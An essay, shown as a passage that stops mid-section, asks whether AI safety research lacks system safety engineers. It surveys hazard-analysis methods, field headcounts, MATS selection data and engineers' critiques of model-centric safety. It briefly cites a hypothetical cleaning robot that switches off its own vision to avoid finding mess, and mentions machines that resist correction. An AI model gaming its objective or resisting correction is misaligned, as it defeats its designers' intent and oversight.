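# The Shortage of System Safety and Reliability Engineers in AI Safety Research

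## What safety engineers do, and why their absence from AI safety is disputed

Safety engineers identify how a machine, a plant or a whole organisation could hurt people, and remove or control those hazards before anyone is hurt. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, chemical companies and armed forces have employed them since the years after the Second World War. AI safety, the research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, is younger and drew most of its first researchers from other fields. Some scholars and engineers from safety engineering think AI safety has suffered as a result. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe wrote that the lessons of decades of software-driven automation "have yet to be absorbed" in AI research and policy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a common answer from AI researchers, that some parts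 of software safety engineering apply to AI but those methods alone cannot make it safe.

### Three claims in one complaint

In this dispute, a safety engineer is someone trained or employed in system safety, reliability or assurance in an industry where a malfunction can kill. People who complain of a shortage tend to combine three claims, none of which follows from the others: that safety engineers are scarce in AI safety, that the field neglected their practices, and that those practices would have helped.

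AI safety could be short of safety engineers and still draw on their work. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), a textbook by a machine-learning researcher, takes principles of safe design from aircraft and nuclear power plants. It refers readers to Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose work recurs throughout this dispute, and to Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents in high-risk technologies. One textbook chapter does not show that anyone at an AI company carries out a hazard analysis, but it does show that the field has not completely neglected safety engineering.

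Hiring more safety engineers would not stop organizations from ignoring their advice. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) retells an Air Force account of a test in an American missile silo. The safety engineer advised against continuing because the oxygen concentration pointed to an imminent catastrophe. The people in charge continued anyway, and a fire destroyed the missile.

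The neglect of safety engineering also does not prove that AI safety has lost anything, because the practice might have done little for the field. The AI side has a serious argument for this view. Safety engineers need to know how a system works and where people will use it, and nobody knows either very well for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, accept that this makes the traditional approach difficult to apply. Their concession carries some weight because they specialise in critical systems and are hard on the AI companies' safety frameworks. Safety engineering could also be useful without there being any shortage of safety engineers, since AI companies might employ plenty of them, follow their advice and be much safer for it.

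Headcounts can show only how scarce safety engineers are. Published documents can show which safety engineering methods AI developers adopted and which they left out, but not whether the omitted methods would have prevented any accidents. Finding that out requires trying them on AI systems or reviewing accidents to see which ones the methods would have prevented.

### The work, from first concept to disposal

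The dispute centres on system safety, the branch of the profession that considers the whole system, including people and organisations. It grew out of American missile programmes. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and investigators mostly blamed the pilots. They could not do so when ballistic missiles exploded, because the missiles had no pilots. According to Leveson, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface but had not considered lowering it again after a drill. The drive mechanism failed when the missile had five feet left to descend.

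Before system safety, engineers used an approach they called fly–fix–fly, in which they flew a machine, investigated the crash, fixed the cause and flew again. The Department of Defense could not risk learning from accidents with nuclear warheads. The Air Force issued its first system-safety specification in 1962, and the department's general standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. The current text is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists its latest amendment as September 2023.

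The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, illness or damage, and risk as the severity of that harm combined with its probability. A gas leak is a hazard, and its risk depends on how likely the gas is to ignite and how many people are nearby.

Safety engineers start work while the system is still a concept. Leveson cites an estimate that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety in the earliest phases, when removing a hazard costs little. The engineers log each hazard and grade its risk. In the American scheme, a mishap that could kill somebody or cost $10 million or more is catastrophic. If it is likely to happen sometime in the life of the item, the risk is "high"; if it is unlikely but possible, the risk is "serious"; and if it is so unlikely that one may assume it will never happen, the risk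 is still "medium". Designers must eliminate the hazard itself to take it off this scale, and training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as elimination.

Safety engineers rank controls in order of preference. Designers should first look for a design without the hazard. If there is none, they should change the design to make the harm rarer or milder, then add devices that interrupt an accident under way, then alarms, and last, signs, procedures and training. A control can also create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, where engineers must ask what happens if that system fails. They therefore repeat the analysis until the list of hazards stops changing. The hazard log stays open after delivery because mishap reports can show that a known risk was higher than anyone thought. It closes only when the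 system is disposed of, which is itself dangerous for explosives or reactor fuel.

People other than the designers must check all this work, and the more critical the function, the more independent they must be. Regulators then add their own review. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the same code can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another.

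Engineers call this side of the work assurance, which means producing justified confidence, open to outside challenge, that a system is acceptably safe. The result is often a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators use safety cases to decide, for example, whether an airliner may carry passengers. Leveson (2026), a safety engineer who distrusts this process, complains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that assurance staff arrive when the design is so far along that everyone hopes they will find nothing. Her example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed at Kandahar in 2006. The accident inquiry concluded that those responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for what might be unsafe.

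Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls are in place, and someone must be responsible for it. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) required programmes to report it to the appropriate authority, who had to accept it. The 2012 edition requires that acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Slides on that edition from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, list who signs: the programme manager for low and medium risks, an official at executive-officer level for serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive for high ones. A representative of the future users must also agree to serious and high risks. In system safety, calling a risk "acceptable" therefore means there is a record of someone accepting it, and an investigator can look up who did.

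### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what it was specified to do for a given time. Suppose a valve in a basement is designed to open whenever the tank above it gets too full, so that the surplus drains through a pipe. The valve has never failed. If a plumber removes the pipe for repair and the tank fills, the valve will open on time and the room will flood, even though the valve has still never failed.

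Leveson describes a real accident of this sort in a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, so the water stayed at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part had met its specification, so better parts would not have helped, but a trivial change to the sequence, opening the water valve before the catalyst valve, would have.

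Parts also break without causing harm, far more often than people notice. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A tank with a larger margin of strength bursts less often, but may create new explosion hazards when it does. Dobbe's first lesson for AI developers is the difference between reliability and safety.

### Four methods for finding hazards

Four methods come up again and again in the dispute, and the flooded basement shows how they differ.

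In **failure modes and effects analysis** (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects upward through the system. For example, a valve might stick shut and make the tank overflow, or stick open and let it drain. FMEA covers broken parts thoroughly, but because it focuses on them, it can easily miss accidents like the flood, in which the valve was not broken.

**Fault tree analysis** works in the opposite direction. The engineer starts from the bad outcome, here water in the room, and traces back through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of events that could cause it. Water could get into the room if the valve opens and the pipe is missing, or if the tank cracks. Engineers first developed the method for large projects such as the Minuteman missile.

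Engineers also use fault trees to calculate failure probabilities, and a well-known mistake is to assume that barriers fail independently when they don't. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one demand in a thousand brings an event that disables all three at once, known as a common-cause failure, they fail together about once in a thousand demands, a thousand times more often. Nuclear engineers justified assuming independence by building barriers on different physical principles, but Leveson points out that replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption.

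The chemical industry developed **HAZOP**, the hazard and operability study. A team goes through the design pipe by pipe and applies a fixed list of guide words to each intended flow, pressure or temperature. For flow, the team considers no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow. A team that also considered "flow somewhere else" would probably have found the missing pipe.

**System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) is Leveson's method and the newest of the four. The analyst maps who or what controls what, then asks when each control action would be unsafe. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give four cases: the controller withholds a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the valve, the analyst quickly finds that opening it is unsafe while the pipe is off.

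The example favors STPA. Leveson argues that the traditional tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the assumption that accidents start with failing components, or with deviations that make components fail, whereas software mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended. The reactor accident supports her claim about software. But STPA is her own method, and she writes that scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning.

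### How safe is safe enough

No method removes every hazard, so somebody has to decide when a risk has been reduced enough. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and specialists speak of risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Under the judgment, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. He may leave the risk alone only if he can show that this sacrifice would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

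A guard that costs £150,000 and prevents harm valued at £100,000 fails an ordinary cost–benefit test. A British employer would probably still have to fit it, because HSE requires a control unless its cost is *grossly* out of proportion to the benefit. The duty to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the same test under the rules for sites where a major chemical accident could happen.

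A safety integrity level specifies how much one protective function must reduce risk. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four levels. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, while level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Higher levels also require stricter development methods and assessors with greater independence.

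Numbers of this kind suit relays and pumps better than software, which does not wear out. For software, the Department of Defense instead uses a "level of rigor". Engineers must analyse and test the software to a depth that depends on how much it does on its own and how bad the worst mishap would be.

### Two communities that grew up apart

Unlike safety engineers, the early writers on AI safety, many of them mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, worried about machines more intelligent than their makers. Nobody had built one, so there were no crashes to investigate or plants to inspect.

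*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) proposed a new field of "AI Safety Engineering" but, despite its title, took little from the existing profession except the name. Its "AI safety engineers" are experts who would vet questions before anyone put them to a confined superintelligent machine, and who know the machine's design, its confinement and the latest work in machine ethics. For oversight, Yampolskiy and Fox looked to the boards that review medical research and to the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed rules for recombinant DNA. They wanted to staff the field with decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, "among other specialists". The paper contains no hazard analysis and cites no system-safety literature. The closest reference is a chapter on assuring the behaviour of adaptive software agents, in a NASA monograph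 series.

Yampolskiy and Fox had reasons for starting afresh, though. Engineers in the older industries put barriers around a hazard, but a machine smarter than its keepers, they thought, would get past any barrier, so confinement could only be a stopgap. The machine would need the right goals and would have to keep them through thousands of rounds of redesigning itself. They also saw a mathematical obstacle in Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound. Such a machine might therefore be unable to prove its own successors safe, a problem the missile engineers had not faced. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox wanted every generation of the machine to supply a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine, which is close to what an assurance engineer would ask for.

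Their publisher, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) used some of the engineers' vocabulary, writing of "high-assurance" general AI. But it doubted that making such AI safe would be just an extension of making narrow AI safe, because a system that acts on its own in arbitrary domains looked particularly hard to verify.

Machine-learning researchers proposed a more practical programme. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, cases in which a designer had one task in mind and the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. They noted that such accidents happen in almost any engineering discipline, but they sorted them by where the machine-learning process goes wrong: a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to check often,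 or bad behaviour while learning. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean.

Amodei and colleagues did consider safety work from outside machine learning. They called the effort to formally verify the US aircraft collision avoidance system, that is, to prove mathematically that it meets its specification, "impressive and successful". They then dismissed it in a sentence because this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. That was a fair remark about formal verification, but it left out hazard analysis, independent checking and the acceptance of residual risk, none of which depends on a mathematical proof.

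The last problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used. What a cleaning robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the researchers wanted a robot that notices the difference and behaves sensibly anyway. A safety engineer would more likely write down the conditions in which the robot is designed to work, called its operational design domain, and keep it out of factories. For a cleaning robot, this approach is cheaper and probably safer. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its makers sell it on the promise that it will work nearly anywhere.

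Dobbe objects that a programme built around objectives and training data leaves out the people and institutions around the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the 2016 problems against real cases to look for what the scheme misses. The two communities shared a conference in November 2024, when Bloomfield and Rushby presented a paper at a UK AI Safety Institute meeting in Berkeley and introduced themselves as outsiders. In critical systems, they wrote, "safety" concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while "security" concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. They found that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms.

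## Surveys, headcounts and publication records: who works in AI safety

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced themselves as outsiders in Berkeley, but it is hard to say how many safety engineers work in AI safety. Surveys and headcounts of the field mostly record where researchers work now, and seldom what they studied or what jobs they held before. One safety engineer asked in a forum post why his profession was absent from AI safety, and the published figures neither confirm nor refute his impression. They provide more information about how people enter the field, which is relevant to why engineers might be missing.

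### How big the field is

About 1,100 full-time equivalents worked in AI safety, according to a count published online in September 2025 (two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent). About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same person had estimated a total of 400 in 2022. The number doing technical research had been growing by 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 750 by autumn 2026.

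The compiler searched for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. Readers soon found mistakes. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 listed, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the relevant risks. The compiler also entered Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40, and seems to have added both to the total.

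Those errors matter less here than the compiler's decision to count only staff at organisations with a reputation for AI safety. An engineer who analyses the hazards of machine learning in cars or pacemakers would not appear, although many people would call that work AI safety.

The compiler also sorted the technical organisations into 17 research topics, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None of the topics is system safety, reliability or assurance. This is weak evidence about staff backgrounds, because each organisation got only one topic. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with 50 technical staff on the list, is listed under "evals", meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave. Any of those 50 who came from the nuclear industry would be counted under "evals" too.

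### What the surveys asked

In spring 2024 a company called AE Studio surveyed about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) explain in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited respondents by posting a form on LessWrong, an internet forum popular in the field, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible reply. They asked about demographics, involvement in alignment, current role, personality, moral values and opinions on research. Their outline of the questionnaire mentions no question about degree subjects or earlier jobs, so respondents were apparently not asked whether they had a background in safety engineering.

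Most of the respondents were under 30, which suggests that the field has few veterans of other professions, since someone who has spent ten years certifying aircraft is usually older than that. The field could still include young people with engineering degrees. The survey form was also on an internet forum, so it probably reached young people more easily than older ones.

More than 55 per cent of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. In free-text answers, they suggested fields such as cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, law, sociology and philosophy. The team's list of these suggestions, which may be incomplete, includes no branch of engineering. Respondents seem to have thought mainly of people who study minds and societies. Few alignment researchers appear to have noticed a shortage of safety engineers, whether or not one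 exists.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Field asked "What best describes what you are currently working on?", with options including academic researcher in AI, industry engineer or researcher in AI, and AI safety researcher or professional. About 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, 9 per cent worked in AI safety and 8 per cent were in some other category. A nuclear safety analyst who had moved to an AI institute would have ticked "AI safety researcher or professional", so the results could not distinguish them from others in that group.

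Field also admitted only people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, which would have excluded most safety engineers. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so nobody could generalise from them to the make-up of AI safety as a whole, even with a better question.

A better question would not have settled the matter by itself, because a small sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose 1 per cent of the field's 1,100 people, 11 in all, were safety engineers. A random sample of 125 would contain one on average, and about one time in four it would contain none. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* people contains nobody of a certain kind, their share of the whole is probably below 3/*n*. For a sample of 125 that is 2.4 per cent, or up to 26 safety engineers in a field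 of 1,100. Somebody would have to survey most of the field or go through its staff lists to tell "a couple of dozen" from "hardly any".

### Fellows and applicants

Training programmes have more information about their participants than an anonymous survey collects. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had helped more than 450 researchers and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Its former fellows therefore make up a fair part of the field, and a record of their earlier careers would be nearly as good as a census of the field.

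MATS (2026) reports on the later careers of its alumni, using a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that 123 of them answered. The survey covered whether they had published, whether they had received funding, and whether they now worked in AI safety, at a frontier AI company, in government or in academia. It was voluntary and drew mostly successful alumni. The figures should also be read with caution because the table puts between 83 and 100 per cent of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the commentary gives "50–80%+". The results do not distinguish former avionics engineers from former physics students.

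The data on applicants have the same gap. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), completed applications rise from 1,184 in the sixth cohort to 2,210 in the tenth. For the tenth, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 35 per cent of applicants, a master's for 32 per cent and a doctorate for 8 per cent, which leaves a quarter unexplained. The breakdown does not cover the subject of the degree. Applicants did describe their background and experience in the first stage, so MATS could probably fill the gap by searching the 2,210 forms for words like "aerospace", "nuclear" and "functional safety".

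### Counting papers instead of people

Even if few safety engineers work in AI safety, their subjects might be common in its literature. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to see what AI safety researchers write about. On 1 November 2023 they searched the publication indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They then followed citations from 11 influential works to find more, which brought the total to 2,783. From these they excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, stated no clear need for safe AI, or concerned one narrow application and offered no wider lesson.

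They sorted the remaining papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted inputs that cause a classifier to make errors. The next largest groups cover, in order, a lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, a lack of enforced control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, and distributions that change over time. The smallest group is "undesirable behavior", which includes machines that resist correction and most of the work on superintelligence.

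Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on technological safety. They compare robustness to noise with the concern for reliability in aviation and nuclear power, and the control of learning agents with control theory. The comparison is fair but limited, because the most common topic on their list is reliability, which safety engineers distinguish from safety. Even if a classifier handles every blurred photograph correctly, someone still has to check whether the system it belongs to is safe.

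The review includes work familiar to safety engineers, such as methods for eliciting safety requirements and procedures for safety verification. There may be more of it than the sample suggests, because safety engineers usually work on a particular aircraft, car or infusion pump, and the rule against narrow applications would have removed many papers on specific products like these. The search terms could also have missed papers that discuss "dependability" or "hazards" without using the word "safe".

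The review is a weak guide to frontier AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, and much of the work of the 1,100 people in the headcount appears there. The review and the headcount therefore cover different populations, though both are described as AI safety. Engineering concerns are widespread if the term includes any peer-reviewed work on making AI robust, but the review provides little information about people at organisations devoted to AI safety.

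Similar topics do not show that AI safety researchers have read the work of safety engineers, because two groups can study rare failures independently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded author affiliations but analysed the papers by risk and by method. One could measure the link between the professions by counting the papers that AI safety researchers wrote with safety engineers, and how often AI safety researchers cite the engineering literature for a method they then use.

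### What it takes to get in

A career guide published in 2022 drew on interviews with eleven AI safety researchers. All eleven had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science or mathematics, and all knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, two overlapping movements that took up AI risk early. The guide recommends linear algebra, probability, calculus, Python and practice in training models, but does not mention hazard analysis. For people who do not specialise in machine learning, one researcher suggested economics, parts of psychology, philosophy, dynamical systems and cybernetics. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, is the nearest of these to safety engineering, since Leveson's STPA also starts from who controls what. Hendrycks, the textbook author, recommended philosophy, complex systems, economics, finance and business.

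By late 2025 the advice had become more practical. In a guide, MATS told applicants to expect coding tests or samples of research work, to know the main models of AI risk, and to build connections with the AI safety community. In its call for 2026, it welcomed people "from a wide range of backgrounds". The range it admits depends on how it marks applications, and the marking scheme for its largest recent cohort is public.

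In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026), an unsigned working analysis, the formula for applicants to the empirical research track is:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical skills score is 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. Relevance is scored 1.0 if the applicant's experience matches the projects directly, 0.85 if it is "adjacent" and 0.60 if it is "distant". Language models graded the applications against these criteria, and roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors.

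Suppose two hypothetical applicants are scored from 0 to 1 on each skill. One is a machine-learning graduate with direct experience who scores 0.7 on everything. The other is a safety engineer who scores 1 for research, mathematics and soft skills, 0.5 for software and 0 for machine learning. The engineer's total depends heavily on how the grader scores a career in aviation.

| Applicant | Research × relevance | Technical | Soft skills | Total |
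|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate, direct | 0.350 | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.700 |
| Safety engineer, "adjacent" | 0.425 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.698 |
| Safety engineer, "distant" | 0.300 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.573 |

An outstanding engineer scores the same as a good graduate if the grader labels hazard analysis "adjacent" to AI safety, but much lower if the grader labels it "distant". I can't tell which label such applicants received, or whether any applied.

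 The formula also applies only to the empirical track, and an engineer might sensibly choose technical governance instead.

The same analysis compares the weights with mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 65 of the 480 applicants who reached the final stage. Marks for research skills and mathematics predicted which applicants they ranked, but marks for machine-learning engineering, the largest part of the technical score, did not. The programme may therefore be screening for a skill its mentors care less about, although the effect of machine-learning skill is hard to see because everyone in the comparison had already passed the screen. The relevance discounts were close to the best possible for predicting mentors' choices, so the discount for distant experience seems to reflect what mentors prefer.

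### Safety engineers already in the field

Some system safety engineers do work in AI safety. In an online discussion of what AI safety can learn from other fields, one commenter wrote that the UK AI Security Institute works with experienced safety analysts from other industries, and that people with such experience tend to work on safety cases. The commenter gave no names or numbers, so this is little more than a lead, though it fits with Bloomfield and Rushby's appearance at the institute's meeting. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had commissioned case studies of safety regimes elsewhere, including the Federal Aviation Administration's standards and the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessments.

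These examples disprove the claim that the field has no safety engineers and no interest in their work. There could still be a shortage, with a handful of engineers working on safety cases at one government institute and hardly any working elsewhere. The best way to check would be to look at job advertisements and staff lists for the teams that write safety cases and risk assessments at AI companies.

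### Would scarcity explain the neglect?

If safety engineers are scarce in AI safety, the order of events suggests that the field's neglect of their methods caused the scarcity, rather than the reverse. Yampolskiy and Fox left safety engineers off their list of wanted specialists in 2012, when there was hardly any staff to recruit. Amodei and colleagues passed over most of the engineers' methods in 2016, before most of today's organisations existed. On this reading, the founders defined the problem first, and the field then hired people who could work on it as defined. A marking scheme that rewards experience close to existing projects would keep the scarcity going.

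Pay and location are a more ordinary explanation. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, or about $65,000 a year, and provides housing. A student may find that generous, but a mid-career engineer would probably have to take a pay cut, and perhaps move a family, with no job guaranteed at the end. A little evidence suggests that money matters more to people outside universities. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers an early 2021 survey in which people interested in AI safety said what would help them. The 89 respondents from industry were more concerned about funding than the 31 academics, and more interested in jobs and fellowships. But the survey is old, and it did not separate safety engineers from web developers.

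Pay and location could keep engineers out of AI safety, but they don't explain why researchers haven't adopted the engineers' methods. A researcher can try a fault tree in an afternoon with a textbook, and nobody has to relocate. If pay and location were the only barriers, one would expect the field to have few safety engineers but many hazard analyses that use their methods.

Engineers may also stay away because they doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. MATS describes itself as a programme for people committed to AI alignment, security and governance, and it expects applicants to know the arguments about catastrophe. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The samples are tiny, and the safety researchers' averages are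 all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The industry respondents were also AI engineers, whose employers sell the technology, and a safety engineer from a chemical plant might be far more suspicious of it. Even so, the industry respondents saw value in safety work, and disagreed more firmly than the safety researchers that it "often slows progress and wastes time" (1.86 against 2.14).

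Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suspect something similar across the whole field. They argue that presenting AI safety as a fight against human extinction may exclude people who care about safe AI but approach it differently. Their review shows that such people exist and publish, but it cannot show that the talk of extinction drove them away, because the two did not ask them.

The belief that safety engineering does not suit frontier AI could explain both why so few safety engineers work in AI safety and why researchers there neglect the field's textbooks. Some researchers do hold this belief. Their main reason is that safety engineers rarely face a system that might be working against them. If this explanation is correct, hiring more engineers would change little unless the researchers changed their minds, and if the researchers are right, there is no reason to persuade them otherwise.

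The UK AI Security Institute apparently has safety analysts and takes a strong interest in safety cases. This is what one would expect if a shortage of system safety engineers causes their methods to be neglected elsewhere, but also if the institute first decided that it wanted safety cases and then looked for people who knew how to write them. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing when the analysts arrived and whether the institute's methods changed before or after.

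## Expert criticism: what safety engineers say AI safety researchers get wrong

In *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Englander (2020) wrote that he repeatedly found AI safety researchers who knew the computer science and machine learning literature, but many had not heard of a larger, more established community working on closely related problems. The community's lack of a settled name probably contributed. Englander listed "Assured Autonomy", "Safety Engineering", and a longer name beginning with testing and evaluation.

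Englander complained only that AI safety researchers did not know the work of safety engineers. Later critics argue that this ignorance led to mistakes. They say AI safety researchers look for safety inside the model, use engineering terms differently from engineers, and have few of the institutions that make warnings hard to ignore.

### Looking for safety inside the model

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who trained in control engineering, makes the first of these criticisms at greatest length. He returned to it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts survey the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical remedies for them. Dobbe objects to the report's glossary, which defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as one or more models combined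 with components such as a user interface or a content filter.

There are no people in that system. Dobbe would include the users, the operators, their instructions and the organisation around them, because safety depends on how all of these work together. An analyst who draws the boundary around the software will also overlook remedies such as training the staff, changing the working rules or banning a particular use.

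Testers can measure reliability on a model alone, and Dobbe thinks the field has been measuring reliability and calling it safety. He gives the example of a face-recognition system that rarely errs, which is more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute the people it recognises. His other example is a weather model that errs fairly often but does little harm in aviation, because crews can correct the forecast with real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

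Roel Dobbe's 2022 chapter, built on seven of Leveson's lessons, includes cases from practice. One, from his paper with Raji on the 2016 "concrete problems", concerns software that predicts where crime will happen. Its developers can adjust the model until its predictions pass a test for bias. But if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become data for the next model, and the bias returns in a way that no test of the model would show.

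The chapter also sets out a tool for finding such routes. In system safety, a controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies these conditions to a risk-classification system that played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. The system could act on the families, but it observed them through illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation does to a household, and had no safeguard among its goals. An analyst who had included the families in the model would have had to consider what happens when the classification is wrong, and would probably have concluded that they needed a proper right of appeal.

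This analysis of the Dutch case came after the event, when people already knew where to look. Dobbe himself warns about hindsight bias when he discusses investigators who blame operators. The case illustrates the method well, but it is poor evidence that a team using the method beforehand would have found the hazard.

Dobbe argues that general-purpose AI should be especially prone to safety problems because of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but software has no such physical limit, so people keep adding functions and patching failures until the only limit is how much a person can understand. Leveson wrote that the most serious problems come when "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of the curse. Its makers cannot explain its inner workings,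 and they hope other companies will build products on it, which puts more distance between the programmers and the people who know the hospital or power grid where it is used.

He concludes in a heading that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but in the text below it he claims only that general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe "in some ways", and that in many safety-critical settings it may be more logical to build a simpler model that engineers can analyse. Cummings (2025), of George Mason University, gave the same advice more bluntly in her keynote slides, where the entry for generative AI is "Never in safety-critical systems".

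This advice about where to install a model seems sound for a reactor control room, but it does less to address the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. For example, someone can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon even if no hospital or power station has installed it.

The International AI Safety Report does discuss system safety, and its definition includes organisational structures and human factors. This partly answers Dobbe's criticism, and he acknowledges it and finds it encouraging. His remaining complaint is that the idea appears at the start of the part on managing risk but not in the executive summary. The omission matters because the report is nearly 300 pages long and many policymakers will read only the summary, but his objection is about emphasis.

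There is also a case for working on the model, because the same model ends up in many products and a change made in training reaches all of them. Supporters of "model-centric governance" argue that acting at training and release can reduce risks downstream, especially from deliberate misuse, according to a critical essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay gives an example of what this approach misses: long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, so a developer who tests single answers may never see the behaviour that harms a lonely user hours into a chat. It also notes that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even when the contract forbids it.

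Dobbe is right about much frontier AI safety work, which consists of testing models and training them to behave. He goes too far if he means that work on models contributes nothing to safety. By his own account, engineers set safety goals for the whole system and then translate them into requirements on the model. Someone has to be able to make a model that meets those requirements, even though the model is not safe by itself.

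### Borrowed words

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observes that AI researchers had been borrowing from safety engineering and cybersecurity for some time, which is nearly the opposite of Englander's starting point. She objects that they lost the meaning of what they borrowed. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits and later joined the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation.

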